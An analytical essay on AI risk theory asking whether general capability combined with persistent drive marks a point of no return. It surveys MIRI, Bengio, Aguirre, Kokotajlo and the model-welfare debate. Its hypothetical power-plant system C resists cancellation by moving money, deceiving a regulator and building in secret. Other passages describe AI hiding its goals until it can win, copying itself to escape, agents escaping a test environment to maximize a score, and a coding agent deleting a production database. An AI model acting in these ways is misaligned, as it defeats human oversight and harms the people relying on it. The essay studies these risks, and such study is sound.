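# Capability and Drive in General AI: Is an AI That Wants Things the Point of No Return?

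## What capability, agency and drive mean here

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. Leading AI companies say they are trying to build one. Suppose they build two with the same abilities. The first carries out a request, then sits idle until the next one. The second has an aim of its own, which it keeps pursuing between requests and which no new instruction can change. Does the danger of people permanently losing their future begin only with the second?

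Some researchers think the point of no return comes when an AI has both great ability and aims of its own. Others reply that a highly capable AI without aims could not exist, because any system able to finish long and difficult work will have aims in every sense that matters. Others expect an AI to have no such aims unless someone builds them in or selects for them. Some think a highly capable AI would be enough to end human control, even if it wanted nothing. People on all sides use the words "capability", "agency" and "drive", often with different meanings, so this section defines them first.

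### Capability, agency and drive

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose researchers expect catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) describes AI companies' goal as AI that can do anything a human can, from solving hard problems in theoretical physics to handling delicate social situations. General capability in this sense is the ability to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as humans, whatever the system is trying to achieve, if anything.

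Some definitions of AGI require more than ability. The computer scientist David Bau quotes one that he credits to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition requires autonomy, a machine that answered every question brilliantly but never acted would not count as an AGI, and AGI would need agency by definition. It is clearer to use a separate term, capability-only AGI, for a system that has general capability, answers or acts when someone asks, and pursues nothing beyond the request. In *The Art of Wanting*, Bau (2026) allows that AI may have met Altman's definition a year or two before he wrote, but he sees nothing in it that wants things the way people do.

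Agency means choosing and carrying out actions in the world in pursuit of a goal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) contrasts a tool told to "send this email" with an agent told to "increase customer satisfaction". The agent has to work out the steps for itself and change them when they fail. It also needs affordances, which are the actions available to it, such as running code, spending money or sending messages. Without any affordances, it could still write a plan, but a person would have to carry it out.

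Agency comes in degrees. The forum essay *AGI isn't just a technology* places a saw, a chess program, a language model and a human along a branching spectrum, and reserves "full agency" for something that pursues goals and chooses its own subgoals. In the comments, two readers disagreed about language models because they meant different things by "agency". One complained that the models showed surprisingly little agency for their intelligence. The other answered that they had an enormous amount, since they wrote plans nobody had asked for and could control robots without extra training. The first replied that the models would use whatever tools people gave them, but had no discernible drive to change the world to their liking and would only "react to stimuli, then go silent again."

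Both could be right, since they were talking about different properties. The first reader thought the models lacked drive, a word with no settled definition in this literature. Here it means a goal that a system pursues across situations without being asked, and that new instructions do not remove. Both conditions are necessary. A calendar assistant may book meetings all year without being prompted, but if its owner can change what it does with a one-sentence instruction, it has only an assigned goal, which comes from its current instructions and changes when they do. An agent could also work on a project for a month and make thousands of decisions alone without having drive.

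Drive therefore falls under what researchers call propensity, which is what a system tends to do when it has a choice. Propensity is distinct from ability, so a test of ability will not reveal drive.

### What people mean when they say that an AI wants something

The least demanding meaning of "wanting" comes from Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). A system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Soares writes that nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals, even without knowing how it worked. He also argues that being good at long tasks and wanting things in this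 sense are nearly the same. Grey and Segerie define agency in almost the same way, using the example of a chess program that reaches checkmate whatever its opponent plays, so in part of the literature "has agency" and "wants things" are close to synonyms.

Reliable steering of this kind can serve an assigned goal as well as a drive. One commenter on Soares's post said that current language models *do* want things when suitably prompted and connected to the right software. That seems correct by the blender test. But their target changes with the prompt, which makes this "wanting" much less alarming than it sounds.

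Lacking drive does not make an AI safe. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models' behavior, counts misunderstandings among the cases of "misaligned goals", as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant starts deleting files. An assistant pursuing an assigned goal can do real damage before anyone notices the mistake, but if it has no drive, it stops when the user tells it to.

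People also say that a system wants something when it pursues that thing because it helps with another goal. This is called an instrumental goal, and the standard example is staying switched on to finish a task. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, argues that nobody has to give a system the goal of survival, since staying in operation and gaining control over its surroundings help it achieve almost any other goal. How widely that reasoning applies is disputed. The important point for the definition is that an instrumental goal lasts only as long as the goal it serves. If the task was the only reason to stay on, cancelling the task removes that reason.

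Animals want things in a fuller sense. Natural selection made them care about food, safety, status and offspring, all of which they can lose. Soares thinks evolution produced goals because goals work, and that the details of human emotion are unlikely to recur in a machine. Bau thinks the fuller sense is the one that matters. He writes that a plant "wants" sunlight much as a thermostat "wants" a temperature, yet nobody consults the houseplant about urban planning. Andy Jones of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, answered that he himself was a plant growing towards the sun. He suspected that he had none of the rich inner process Bau had in mind, but still behaved like someone who wants things. Bau replied that his point had never been inner richness, but that people have to live with the consequences of their choices and can come to harm, while an AI has "no skin in the game".

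Bau may well be right about that, but the claim is about whose wants should count, which is little help in predicting what a system will do. A system whose wants shouldn't count can still do damage, just as tree roots can break drains.

Felt desire, the last of these, is the conscious experience of wanting. Bengio uses the same plant example as Bau. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published on 11 September 2026 after a run of serious incidents with AI agents, he explains that "seek" and "try" are shorthand for a mechanism, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight. After enough trial-and-error training, a system acts *as if* it were pursuing the things that earned it reward, and describing it that way helps predict what it will do. "Nothing in the argument depends on these systems having subjective experiences," he writes, and he refers only to observable outputs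 and the training that produced them. Grey and Segerie similarly say that a system that can tell when people are watching it and changes its behavior accordingly could be entirely unconscious and no less dangerous.

The arguments that an AI is dangerous if it wants things assume that the system reliably steers towards an outcome and that its target survives a change of instructions. Instrumental goals then explain how a harmless-looking target could bring the system into conflict with people. None of these arguments assumes that the system feels desire or has an animal's self-interest. Self-interest still comes up in the debate about where drives come from, because people who doubt that machines will develop drives often say that only evolution produces them. The arguments that capability alone is enough to make an AI dangerous don't require the machine to want anything.

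### Where a goal could get into a model

Today's general-purpose systems are language models, and Bengio divides their training into two stages. Each gives goals a different way in.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate what people have written, along with related images and video. Nearly all its knowledge of the world comes from this stage. The people who wrote the text had their own goals, and in Bengio's account the patterns the model learns include those goals. A model can write like someone who is afraid to die because it was trained on text by many people who were.

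The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model tries something and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Bengio distinguishes three uses. The first teaches the model to write out private reasoning before it answers problems whose answers a computer can check. The second teaches it to act, using software tools and dealing with people to complete tasks. The third rewards conduct that human raters approve of, or that another AI predicts they would approve of.

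Training uses the scores only to adjust the network. The scores stop when training ends, but the system keeps behaving as though they were still coming. The finished model contains no written statement of its goal, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour what it learned to pursue. That may be close to what the trainers meant, or it may be something else that happened to earn the same scores, such as pleasing the raters, who, as Bengio notes, can be flattered and deceived. Researchers call a system reward-seeking when it acts to get high scores from whatever grades its work, even against the wishes of its users or developers.

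A trained model does nothing between calls. It becomes an agent through a scaffold, which is software that feeds it observations, carries out its outputs and calls it again. Scaffolds are easy to write. One participant in the discussion of *AGI isn't just a technology* recalled that in June 2020 somebody needed only a few weeks to connect OpenAI's model to a command line and try to make it autonomous. A goal can be in the scaffold, as written instructions that anyone with access can read and edit. It can also be in the network itself, where at present only more training is likely to change it, and the kind of drive that worries people is mostly found there.

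### The point of no return

The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer regain control over their future. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave the phrase its usual meaning in writing on AI risk. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) told people who planned their careers around forecasts of when AI would take over that they should focus instead on the day when those who work against the risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce" it. That day could come years before any AI governs anything. Kokotajlo credits the philosopher Toby Ord with much the same thought, that people should attend to when something can still be done rather than when the event happens.

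He gives three cases in which it is too late although nothing has visibly gone wrong:

- A superhuman agent is still confined to its developer's computers. Nobody knows how to make it share human aims, rivals will soon release their own versions, and there is no time left to persuade them not to.
- Weak, narrow AI systems have spread through the economy. They earn so much money that politics will no longer permit a slowdown, while abilities improve much faster than safety methods.
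- AI tools for persuasion have damaged public reasoning so badly that no government or laboratory will take the risk seriously.

Only the first involves an AI with great ability and aims of its own. In the other two, only people have aims, and they still lose the power to change course. So the man who popularised the phrase did not think an AI with a will was the only way to get there. *Persuasion Tools* (2020), which he posted in November, explores the persuasion case at more length. Its full title raises the possibility that AI could take over "without AGI or agency", though he expected the tools to improve slowly and do moderate harm.

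Later writers use "point of no return" for other events. Grey and Segerie use it for the stage when AI that copies itself from computer to computer hides its copies well enough that nobody can restore oversight. A 2026 *Q&A* from the Institute for Security and Technology uses it for something policymakers must be warned about beforehand. The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines loss of control without the phrase. Its definition, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), is that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible". The point of no return is the case where it is impossible. Even then, the paper adds, extinction need not follow, and people might live on at the margins of a world they can no longer control.

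Many events called "loss of control" fall well short of this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) observes that, by this description, it has arguably already happened, as when a coding system deleted a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The deletion harmed the company but left everyone else as able to act as before.

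Most of these definitions concern control over an AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes that people are in control when they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a desired state of the world. Under this definition, control comes in degrees, and one group can have it while another has lost it. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if their lives are disrupted enough. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports a related distinction from Bengio between active loss, where the system undermines human control, and passive loss, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Active loss seems to involve a system with a drive, or at least a badly chosen assignment, but passive loss can happen without either.

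The gap between the point of no return and visible harm matters because governments tend to act on harm they can see. If control can be lost without visible harm, governments that wait for a disaster may act too late. In Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a conversation with the head of an AI company. The executive expected no effective government intervention before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and regarded that as the best case. In the other case, governments don't intervene, and a larger and perhaps irreversible disaster comes later.

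The point of no return may be less sharp than the phrase suggests. Kokotajlo allows that influence could decline over several years, and that the decline might already have begun. The point also depends on who is acting and what means they have. A small research group may have no useful options left while a large state still has several. It is safer to treat the point of no return as a limit on when action can still help than as a specific date.

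### Four systems and a power plant

Four imaginary systems make the distinctions easier to hold on to.

- A is a superhuman question-answerer. It has general capability and no way to act except by replying.
- B is as able as A and acts in the world. It does the tasks people assign, and stops when they are finished or withdrawn.
- C is as able as B and has the same affordances, but it goes on pursuing a goal after its instructions change.
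- D is a weak version of C. It has the same persistence and much less skill.

A and B differ in agency, B and C in drive, and C and D in capability. Suppose an electricity company gives each of them the job of designing and building a power plant, then cancels the job halfway through.

A answers questions with drawings, safety calculations, a list of suppliers and a plan for the permits, all better than any engineering firm could produce. People file the permits, sign the contracts and pour the concrete, and if the drillers hit soft ground, somebody has to notice and ask A again. If the company cancels the project, people stop asking questions, and A has no activity of its own to stop. The company may still be left with a half-built plant that nobody on its staff fully understands, and anyone who thinks capability alone is dangerous will want to examine that more closely.

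B gets the job together with a bank account, an email address and access to the site's machinery. It places orders, pays deposits and finds another turbine maker when the first goes bankrupt. Under the blender test, B wants the plant built. It also picks up instrumental goals, such as holding back enough cash for the winter. When the company cancels, B no longer has the target or the instrumental goals. It halts the work and, if the company asks, cancels the orders and recovers what money it can. B does all this by definition, but it is unclear whether anyone could build it, because an AI that can work around a supplier's bankruptcy might use the same skill to work around a cancellation. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether it would.

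C does the first half of the job exactly as B does. How it responds to the cancellation depends on its goal. If the goal is a finished plant, the cancellation is an obstacle. C might move money before the accounts close, convince a regulator that a half-built plant is more dangerous than a complete one, or acknowledge the order and keep building through contractors who never hear of it. But if the plant was only a means to something else, such as electricity for C's own computers, C may drop it without resisting and look for power elsewhere. The company could not then tell C from B. Obeying one cancellation is therefore weak evidence that a system has no drive, and weaker still if the system can work out that the cancellation is a test.

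C could pass the point of no return months before it disobeys, while construction is on schedule and everyone is pleased. This would happen once C had spread enough money, copies and contacts beyond the company's reach that no order to stop would work.

D responds to the cancellation with the same persistence but little skill. It retries a payment from a closed account and emails the crew to come back on Monday, which prompts the foreman to call head office. Someone revokes its passwords that morning. The company loses some money but learns that the system it bought keeps pursuing its goal after a cancellation. However, D is harmless only while it is weak, and further training that raised its ability without changing its goal would turn it into C.

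## The view that capability combined with drive is the threshold

In the power-plant example, only C, which has both great ability and a drive, can make a mistake permanent. Some researchers expect the same of real AI. They think people can no longer recover once a single system has both great ability and a stubborn goal, and that neither is enough by itself. The fullest versions of this view are two long arguments from early 2025, although the threshold in each differs slightly from "capability plus drive".

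### Bengio's three conditions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) identify three "pillars" of agency: affordances, intelligence (the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it) and goal-directedness (the capacity to prefer some outcomes in the world to others). They argue that a system needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, the worst of which end in human extinction. Removing any one, they conclude, would deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk.

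Removing intelligence means keeping the system narrow. An AI that only drives a car pursues a goal and acts on the world, but it doesn't know enough about anything else to plan how to evade its owners' control. Removing affordances means leaving the system unable to act on the world, like a person with locked-in syndrome, who may still be very intelligent. A system without goal-directedness answers questions but has no preference about what results from its answers.

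Bengio and his co-authors say "most" because there are exceptions. Several narrow systems might collude, or a person could ask a system with no goals how to build a weapon. Removing a useful system's affordances is also hard, since even an AI on an isolated computer exchanges messages with operators who can log in to other systems, spend money and act in the physical world. Ability also creates affordances, because a system that is good at hacking or persuasion can do more than its designers planned. Their own design, a question-answering system called Scientist AI, restricts two of the three conditions as a margin of safety.

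Each condition comes in degrees, so there would be no particular day on which AI became dangerous. The danger can be pictured as the product of three numbers, which stays small while any of them is near zero and grows quickly once all three are large. Bengio and colleagues seem to accept that the change would be gradual, since they doubt that there will be a definite "AGI moment" and expect the risk to climb as skills such as persuasion and hacking improve. The risk could therefore rise some way before people agreed that it was rising.

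### What it takes to have a goal

The most original part of the paper is its account of goals. It defines a goal-directed agent as one that "breaks an a priori symmetry" by preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal.

Suppose a weather program forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain because that is what the records support. This forecast involves no choice, and any other perfect forecaster with the same records would give the same number. A second program raises the figure to 80 per cent because people complain more about getting wet than about carrying umbrellas. That program has a preference, which it could not have got from the weather records. Bengio and his co-authors make the same point about classifiers, which are programs that sort things into categories. A classifier has no preference if it only learns the probabilities in its data, but it does have one if it gives a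 category twice the weight the data support.

A goal is an arbitrary choice in the sense that the opposite goal was just as possible. A chess program, for example, could aim to lose under the same rules. A system can work out a fact again because the evidence is still there, but it can't work out from the evidence which outcome it is supposed to favour. A goal therefore needs a persistent state that records the choice, or the system will not keep steering in the same direction.

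That seems right, but it rules out less than one might hope, because either the trained network or a scaffold can keep the record. According to the paper, a model that has only learned to predict text is not goal-directed, but a suitable scaffold can make it behave as if it were by putting the goal in the text and asking what a person with that goal would do next. Wiping the model's memory between calls would not remove the record from either place.

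### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) takes a similar position based on a different list of properties. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. He proposes reading AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence", which combines autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In March 2025 he thought that only humans had all three to a high degree, and that the gravest risks would come from machines that also did.

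Systems with only one of the three properties (autonomy, generality and high ability) worry Aguirre least. Examples are a program that bids in auctions, which is only autonomous, a small language model, which is only general, and the Go program AlphaGo, which is extremely able at a single game. Systems with two are more useful and more dangerous. A personal assistant might be general and autonomous without being very clever. A self-driving car is able and autonomous but narrow. A passive "oracle" could know nearly everything but only answer questions. Aguirre thinks people can probably manage such systems, with "major efforts". He says only that they are not *inherently* unsafe, and illustrates the distinction with a chainsaw, which injures careless users, and a pet tiger, which may injure even a careful owner.

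He also allows that an autonomous AI of roughly human ability could be manageable, since society already more or less copes with many clever people who act for themselves. He worries that developers would not stop there. An AGI could help design its successor, and competition would push its owners to let it.

In a footnote, Aguirre concedes the weakest point in this scheme, which is that pushing hard on any one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable intelligence that nobody can easily turn into an autonomous one. Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could ask a question-answering system what an agent with a certain goal would do, carry out the answer, report what happened, and ask again. So even if a capability-only AGI is on the safe side of the threshold, anyone with access to it could move it across with a fairly short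 program. The resulting agent's goal would at least be in that program, where others could change it if the program's author let them.

### Acting alone and preferring something

Aguirre's and Bengio's lists are easy to confuse because both have three items and include intelligence. Aguirre's "autonomy" refers to how much a system does without a person's input or oversight, while Bengio's "goal-directedness" refers to whether the system prefers anything.

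Preference and autonomy are separate properties. The forecaster that exaggerates the chance of rain has a preference but no autonomy. A bare text predictor that somebody connected to the internet and forgot about would have autonomy but no preference. It would keep posting whatever words seemed most likely to come next, with nobody watching, and would not favour any outcome. It might still cause a lot of trouble, but it would not try to get around someone who came to unplug it.

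Aguirre uses a separate scale, from "obedient" to "sovereign", to describe whose goals a system serves. A sovereign system acts mainly on its own goals. He thinks that sovereignty and autonomy tend to go together, and calls an obedient autonomous agent a concept "in tension", though he adds that such systems would be very useful for just that reason. He also counts self-direction, the ability to develop and pursue one's own goals, among the ingredients of autonomy that AI still lacked. He gave a 40 per cent chance that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to bring it to human level, 45 per cent that developers would have to combine known techniques, and 15 per cent that they would need new ones. He dismisses the claim that AI can't have its own goals as "absolute nonsense". In his view, people see few such goals in popular chatbots because developers train them out, and developers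 could just as easily train them in.

System B, the obedient builder of power plants, is a hard case for both accounts. It is autonomous, general and intelligent, so Aguirre would count it as full AGI. It also meets all three of Bengio's conditions, since it prefers a finished plant to an unfinished one while the job lasts. But B has no drive. Strictly speaking, then, Aguirre and Bengio put the threshold at capability plus *agency*, and they expect drive to follow, either because of faulty training or because keeping power helps with almost any goal. The step from B to C, where an agent starts to hold on to a goal that people have withdrawn, needs a separate argument.

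### Why there might be no way back

Neither work sets out the case for irreversibility as a list of premises, but one can be drawn from their arguments. Each premise is disputed.

1. *A highly capable AI could exist without any drive.* Researchers who think that capability brings wanting with it, such as Soares, deny this.
2. *People can correct the mistakes of a capable AI that has no drive.* Those who think capability alone could end human control deny this.
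3. *Sooner or later some highly capable AI will have a drive towards something people do not want.* Those who think intelligence does not produce drives deny this, unless somebody sets out to build one.
4. *The drive gives the system a reason to resist correction.* Critics of the idea that almost any goal leads to seeking survival and power deny this, or accept it only for some goals.
5. *Its ability and affordances give it the means to resist.* People who put their trust in confinement and monitoring deny this.
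6. *Once it has resisted successfully, people cannot regain control.* Those who expect bargaining, or rival AIs, to keep any one system in check deny this.

A faulty tool can usually be corrected with enough attempts. If each attempt to repair a program has an even chance of working, the fault has about one chance in a thousand of surviving ten attempts. This calculation assumes that the program does not respond to the attempts. If it hides the fault from the people looking for it, or learns from each failed repair how to defeat the next, the tenth attempt may be less likely to work than the first.

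Repeated attempts, however, can raise the odds of escape. If a system that wants to escape has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding each month, the chance of at least one escape over five years is about 45 per cent. This estimate is too pessimistic if people can see failed attempts, because they would respond as they did to D, by revoking its passwords. But Bengio and colleagues argue that a system weaker than its keepers would do best to hide its goal and behave well until it could win. The exception they note is a system that learns a new version will replace it, which may act early despite poor odds because waiting has become a worse option. Developers could in principle fake such a replacement to expose a hidden goal, though Bengio and colleagues would want them to try it only with extreme care and in an isolated environment.

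The same paper describes two technical ways an AI could acquire an unwanted drive. People may state a goal badly, so that the system does what they said and not what they meant. Or they may state it well, but the system may still learn a different goal, which shows only after training. Some people might also give an AI drive on purpose, because they want AI to replace humanity or just because they want a more lifelike companion. Aguirre thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make an AI reliably care about what people care about. He compares an AI that lacks this concern to a psychopath who knows what others consider wrong and follows the rules when it suits him.

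The argument depends most on its last premise, which has less support than the others. Aguirre himself observes that a rogue AI might be a fairly minor risk if people could still shut it down. Bengio and his co-authors argue that people might not be able to. An AI can copy itself, and if it is preserving its goals and not a particular machine, deleting one copy achieves little. They also expect any bargain between people and an AI to last only as long as both sides need it. Two nuclear powers keep the peace because each can destroy the other, and a predator that ate the last of its prey would starve. An AI that could run its own power stations and factories would have neither reason for restraint. They think invasive species are a closer comparison, since companies are designing AI to do the things people do, and native species often do badly against a competitor with large advantages.

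These analogies make it plausible that a very unequal contest would go badly for people, but they can't show how unequal it would be, or whether several AIs with different goals would hold one another back. The authors claim only that nobody has shown such scenarios to be impossible, and that with stakes this high the burden of proof should fall on those who want to take the risk. Aguirre goes further and calls the loss of control "extremely likely" on the present course. That confidence is hard to justify when the conclusion depends on a chain of premises. Someone who gave each of the last four premises a 90 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all four together a chance of about 66 per cent, which is still alarming.

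The rival views weaken the argument to different degrees. If Soares is right, combining capability with drive is as deadly as its critics fear, but every sufficiently capable system already has both, so in practice the threshold is capability. If intelligence does not produce drives, combining the two may still be irreversible, but it would happen only if people chose to do it. Both views keep the point of no return at the combination, but the view that capability alone is enough moves it, because people could then lose control to a system that never resisted anything.

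Aguirre partly agrees with that view. He describes chief executives and military commanders who hand over one decision after another to an AI, because their competitors have done so and because its advice is good, until they do nothing but click "yes, go ahead". He expects this to happen even with AI that obeys. He thinks the danger is most acute when an AI has all three properties, but that people could also lose control in other ways.

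### Would teaching a model to value its welfare create a drive?

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, thinks that its rival Anthropic now risks building the dangerous kind of system by its own efforts. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) maintains that AIs feel nothing and have no underlying motivations, and that they should stay that way. He objects to the constitution Anthropic uses in training Claude, which says the company is not sure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally. Suleyman argues that a model which learns this about itself will come to act as though people owed it freedoms and protections. He writes that controlling something more capable than humanity is hard enough, and that controlling something that also believes it has rights "may well be impossible".

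He repeated the point on a podcast. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (December 2026) quotes him as saying that telling a model in training that its welfare matters is "setting things up to be extremely difficult to control". He objected to the passages that invite Claude to act as a conscientious objector, and called the approach a self-fulfilling prophecy. Anthropic has also banned sustained, pointless cruelty towards its models, and it held a "retirement interview" with an older model, Claude Opus 3, about what it would like to happen next. Suleyman said "Not while I'm around" when asked whether Microsoft would do anything similar.

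A serious argument for this view doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious. If a system values its own welfare, being switched off may be the harm it is trying to avoid, and cancelling its task would not remove that reason to resist. Valuing its own welfare would be a drive in the full sense. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also worried that human empathy and the habit of seeing consciousness in machines would lead people to build self-preserving AI.

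But a model can learn that its moral status is uncertain without learning to defend itself, just as a person can think an order unfair and still obey it. Under the constitution, Claude should also generally put safety first when its aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Whether the reassurance about oversight outweighs the talk of welfare depends on what training does, and neither side can settle that by reading the document. It would help to train the same model with and without the welfare passages and then try to shut both versions down.

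One of Suleyman's examples both supports and weakens his argument. He asks readers to imagine that the AI agents that broke out of a test environment in 2026 had also believed that people were imprisoning them unjustly. That belief might well have made them worse, but by his account they deceived people and escaped just to maximize a benchmark score.

People who take model welfare seriously mostly agree that pursuing it could go wrong. Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* (2025) calls the matter an open question. Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare there, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that putting welfare above every other consideration would be "very bad". If a model claimed to be sentient and asked for unmonitored computing power, internet access and an enormous budget, he would refuse. The essay *Understand, align, cooperate* grants that safety and welfare sometimes conflict,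 but argues that many of the best measures for protecting AI systems would also protect people. It brings Suleyman's own charge against the other side: people who keep insisting on the conflict may produce it, because they will miss the measures that serve both.

A sharper reply is that the opposite kind of training is also dangerous. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of 115 models, treats trained denial of inner states as an alignment failure because it teaches models to misrepresent themselves. Such training also sets a precedent that the stronger party in a relationship may decide what goes on inside the weaker one, and AI is likely to become the stronger party. Suleyman could answer that a denial is not a misrepresentation if there is nothing inside to report, but he admits that the science of consciousness is unsettled. A model that flatly denied having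 any experience would therefore claim more certainty than its trainers have. Training a model to say nothing either way might avoid both problems, if it could hold to that when people keep asking.

Concern for AI welfare could also weaken human control without any change in the model. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) warns that political rights for AI might forbid intrusive monitoring or tests that rely on deceiving the system. Such a law would bind developers even if their model was docile, and it would remove one of the few ways of telling B from C.

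## The view that capability brings wanting with it

The threshold at capability plus drive matters only if a highly capable system could lack drive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) captures the usual intuition that people fear a machine that wants something, not one that merely knows a lot. Nate Soares thinks any machine able to do enough will want things. In his view, people can describe a capability-only AGI but could not keep one for long, and anyone who waits for signs of drive before worrying will find that it arrived with the capability.

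### The argument from long tasks

Soares posted *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* in November 2023 to answer people who had noticed that language models did not seem to want much. They were asking when everyone who had predicted goal-seeking machines would change their minds. Soares pointed out that these models were also bad at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects or writing a series of books full of foreshadowing. He claimed the two observations were more or less the same fact.

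Soares points out that someone who sets out to build a power plant has to bring a large and only partly visible world into one particular state, and that problems will come up that nobody foresaw. To finish such a task, a system has to notice each problem, get around it and return to the original target. Returning to the same target whatever happens is what Soares means by wanting in the behaviourist sense. He writes that to imagine an AI succeeding at long tasks without more of this wanting is to imagine a contradiction, or at least "an extreme surprise".

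The longer a task is, the more reliably a system must recover from setbacks to finish it. A system that recovers from 99 per cent of setbacks will finish a task with ten setbacks about 90 per cent of the time, but a task with 200 only about 13 per cent of the time. To finish the longer task 80 per cent of the time, it has to recover from about 99.9 per cent of setbacks. Developers who train systems on long tasks and reinforce whatever succeeds are therefore selecting strongly for persistence, whether or not they intend to.

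In an earlier comment, Soares had argued against the obvious way out, a planner that wants nothing and writes down the whole plan at the start, with an instruction for every contingency, for somebody else to follow. Such a plan would be impossibly large. A biologist chooses each experiment after seeing the last result, and sometimes a result forces her to rethink what she is studying. The plan would have to include that rethinking for every possible result. A question-answering system asked for such a plan could fail, reply that somebody should run a reasoner as events unfold, or ask for a steady supply of observations and return one step at a time. In the last two cases something is steering in real time, and calling it an "oracle" makes it no safer. System A in the power-plant example also works one step at a time, since people go back to it whenever the drillers hit soft ground.

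MIRI gives the chess program Stockfish as a small existing example. Stockfish changes its plans at once when an opponent spoils them, but it keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does. MIRI doesn't think such persistence is enough for superintelligence, but thinks it is very close to necessary. Wanting in this sense can be very limited, though. As a commenter on Soares's post observed, a chess program does nothing if someone tips over the board. It has no information about the table or the off switch, so it persists only within the game. The argument becomes alarming only for systems whose targets and knowledge extend to the real world, where AI companies want their systems to work.

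A reviewer who voted against including the post in the forum's selection of the best from 2023 still thought it had one important insight. People worried about AI are relieved that language models don't pursue long-run goals by themselves, but investors who want an AI that can found and run a company as well as Jeff Bezos are disappointed, and they are paying people to change this.

### How the 2025 book restates it

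Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, gave the argument its own chapter in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Learning to Want*, the summary of that chapter on the book's website, says that an AI built to do impressive enough things will tend to end up wanting things. This claim covers more than long tasks, but it is milder because it uses "tend" rather than "contradiction".

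A companion essay, *The Road to Wanting*, explains why wanting would be so effective for getting things done. A thermostat keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in most weather, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it runs the heater forever. Animals do better, but sometimes only slightly. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow and go inside to inspect it. He moved the cricket a few inches while she was inside, and she came out, dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He reported getting her to repeat this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp caught on after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. *The Road to Wanting* speculates that a beaver may treat a leak in its dam as something to stop by whatever means work, and go looking for sound twigs if the first ones break.

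A beaver relies less than a thermostat on a fixed routine and more on predicting what its actions will do, so it can cope with more kinds of obstacle. Yudkowsky and Soares think this ability evolved repeatedly because even a little of it is useful. They expect AI training to reinforce it too.

They also compare two drivers, one who has memorised the turns from one place to another and one who has learned the map and can plot a route between any two points. The comparison is strong support for the claim that planning beats memorised routine. It is weaker support for the claim that a planner will cling to a goal, because the driver who knows the map can also most easily change course when a passenger wants to go somewhere else.

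Even if capability did not lead to agency by itself, people might build agency in. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares note that companies are trying to make AI act more like an agent because users want it and investors are excited about it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that AI that only advises will lose out to AI that acts. Agents are better at acting and also at learning, because the methods they use to choose actions can also choose which data to study and how long to think. This is a strong reason to doubt that A would stay as it is, but the pressure comes from people who want more useful products and could in principle decide otherwise.

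The computer scientist Lance Fortnow rejects the book's premise. In Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), he writes that a computer follows its instructions, and that behaviour that looks goal-directed comes from its training and is not evidence of independent agency. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of this, because they make no claim about desire inside the machine. People in a system's way have little reason to care where its persistence came from. Fortnow's objection is stronger against anyone who concludes from persistence alone that the machine has its own agenda.

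### Wants that nobody chose

Soares does say that the agenda may be the machine's own, though he admits he gives even less argument for this. A system trained to hit a target has to want something, but not necessarily that target. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and it produced people who like good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Those wants led to descendants fairly reliably until people invented birth control. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the book's parallel example of sucralose, which has no nutritional value but satisfies a taste for sweetness that evolved because sugar contains energy. Training likewise rewards an AI's behaviour without controlling which want produces it.

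*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a longer report, combines the two claims. It considers AI that can do novel science, which it equates with doing years of human labour, with many chances along the way to do something irreversible. It predicts that the abilities this requires, together with the imprecision of training on behaviour, will produce goal-directed systems with the wrong goals.

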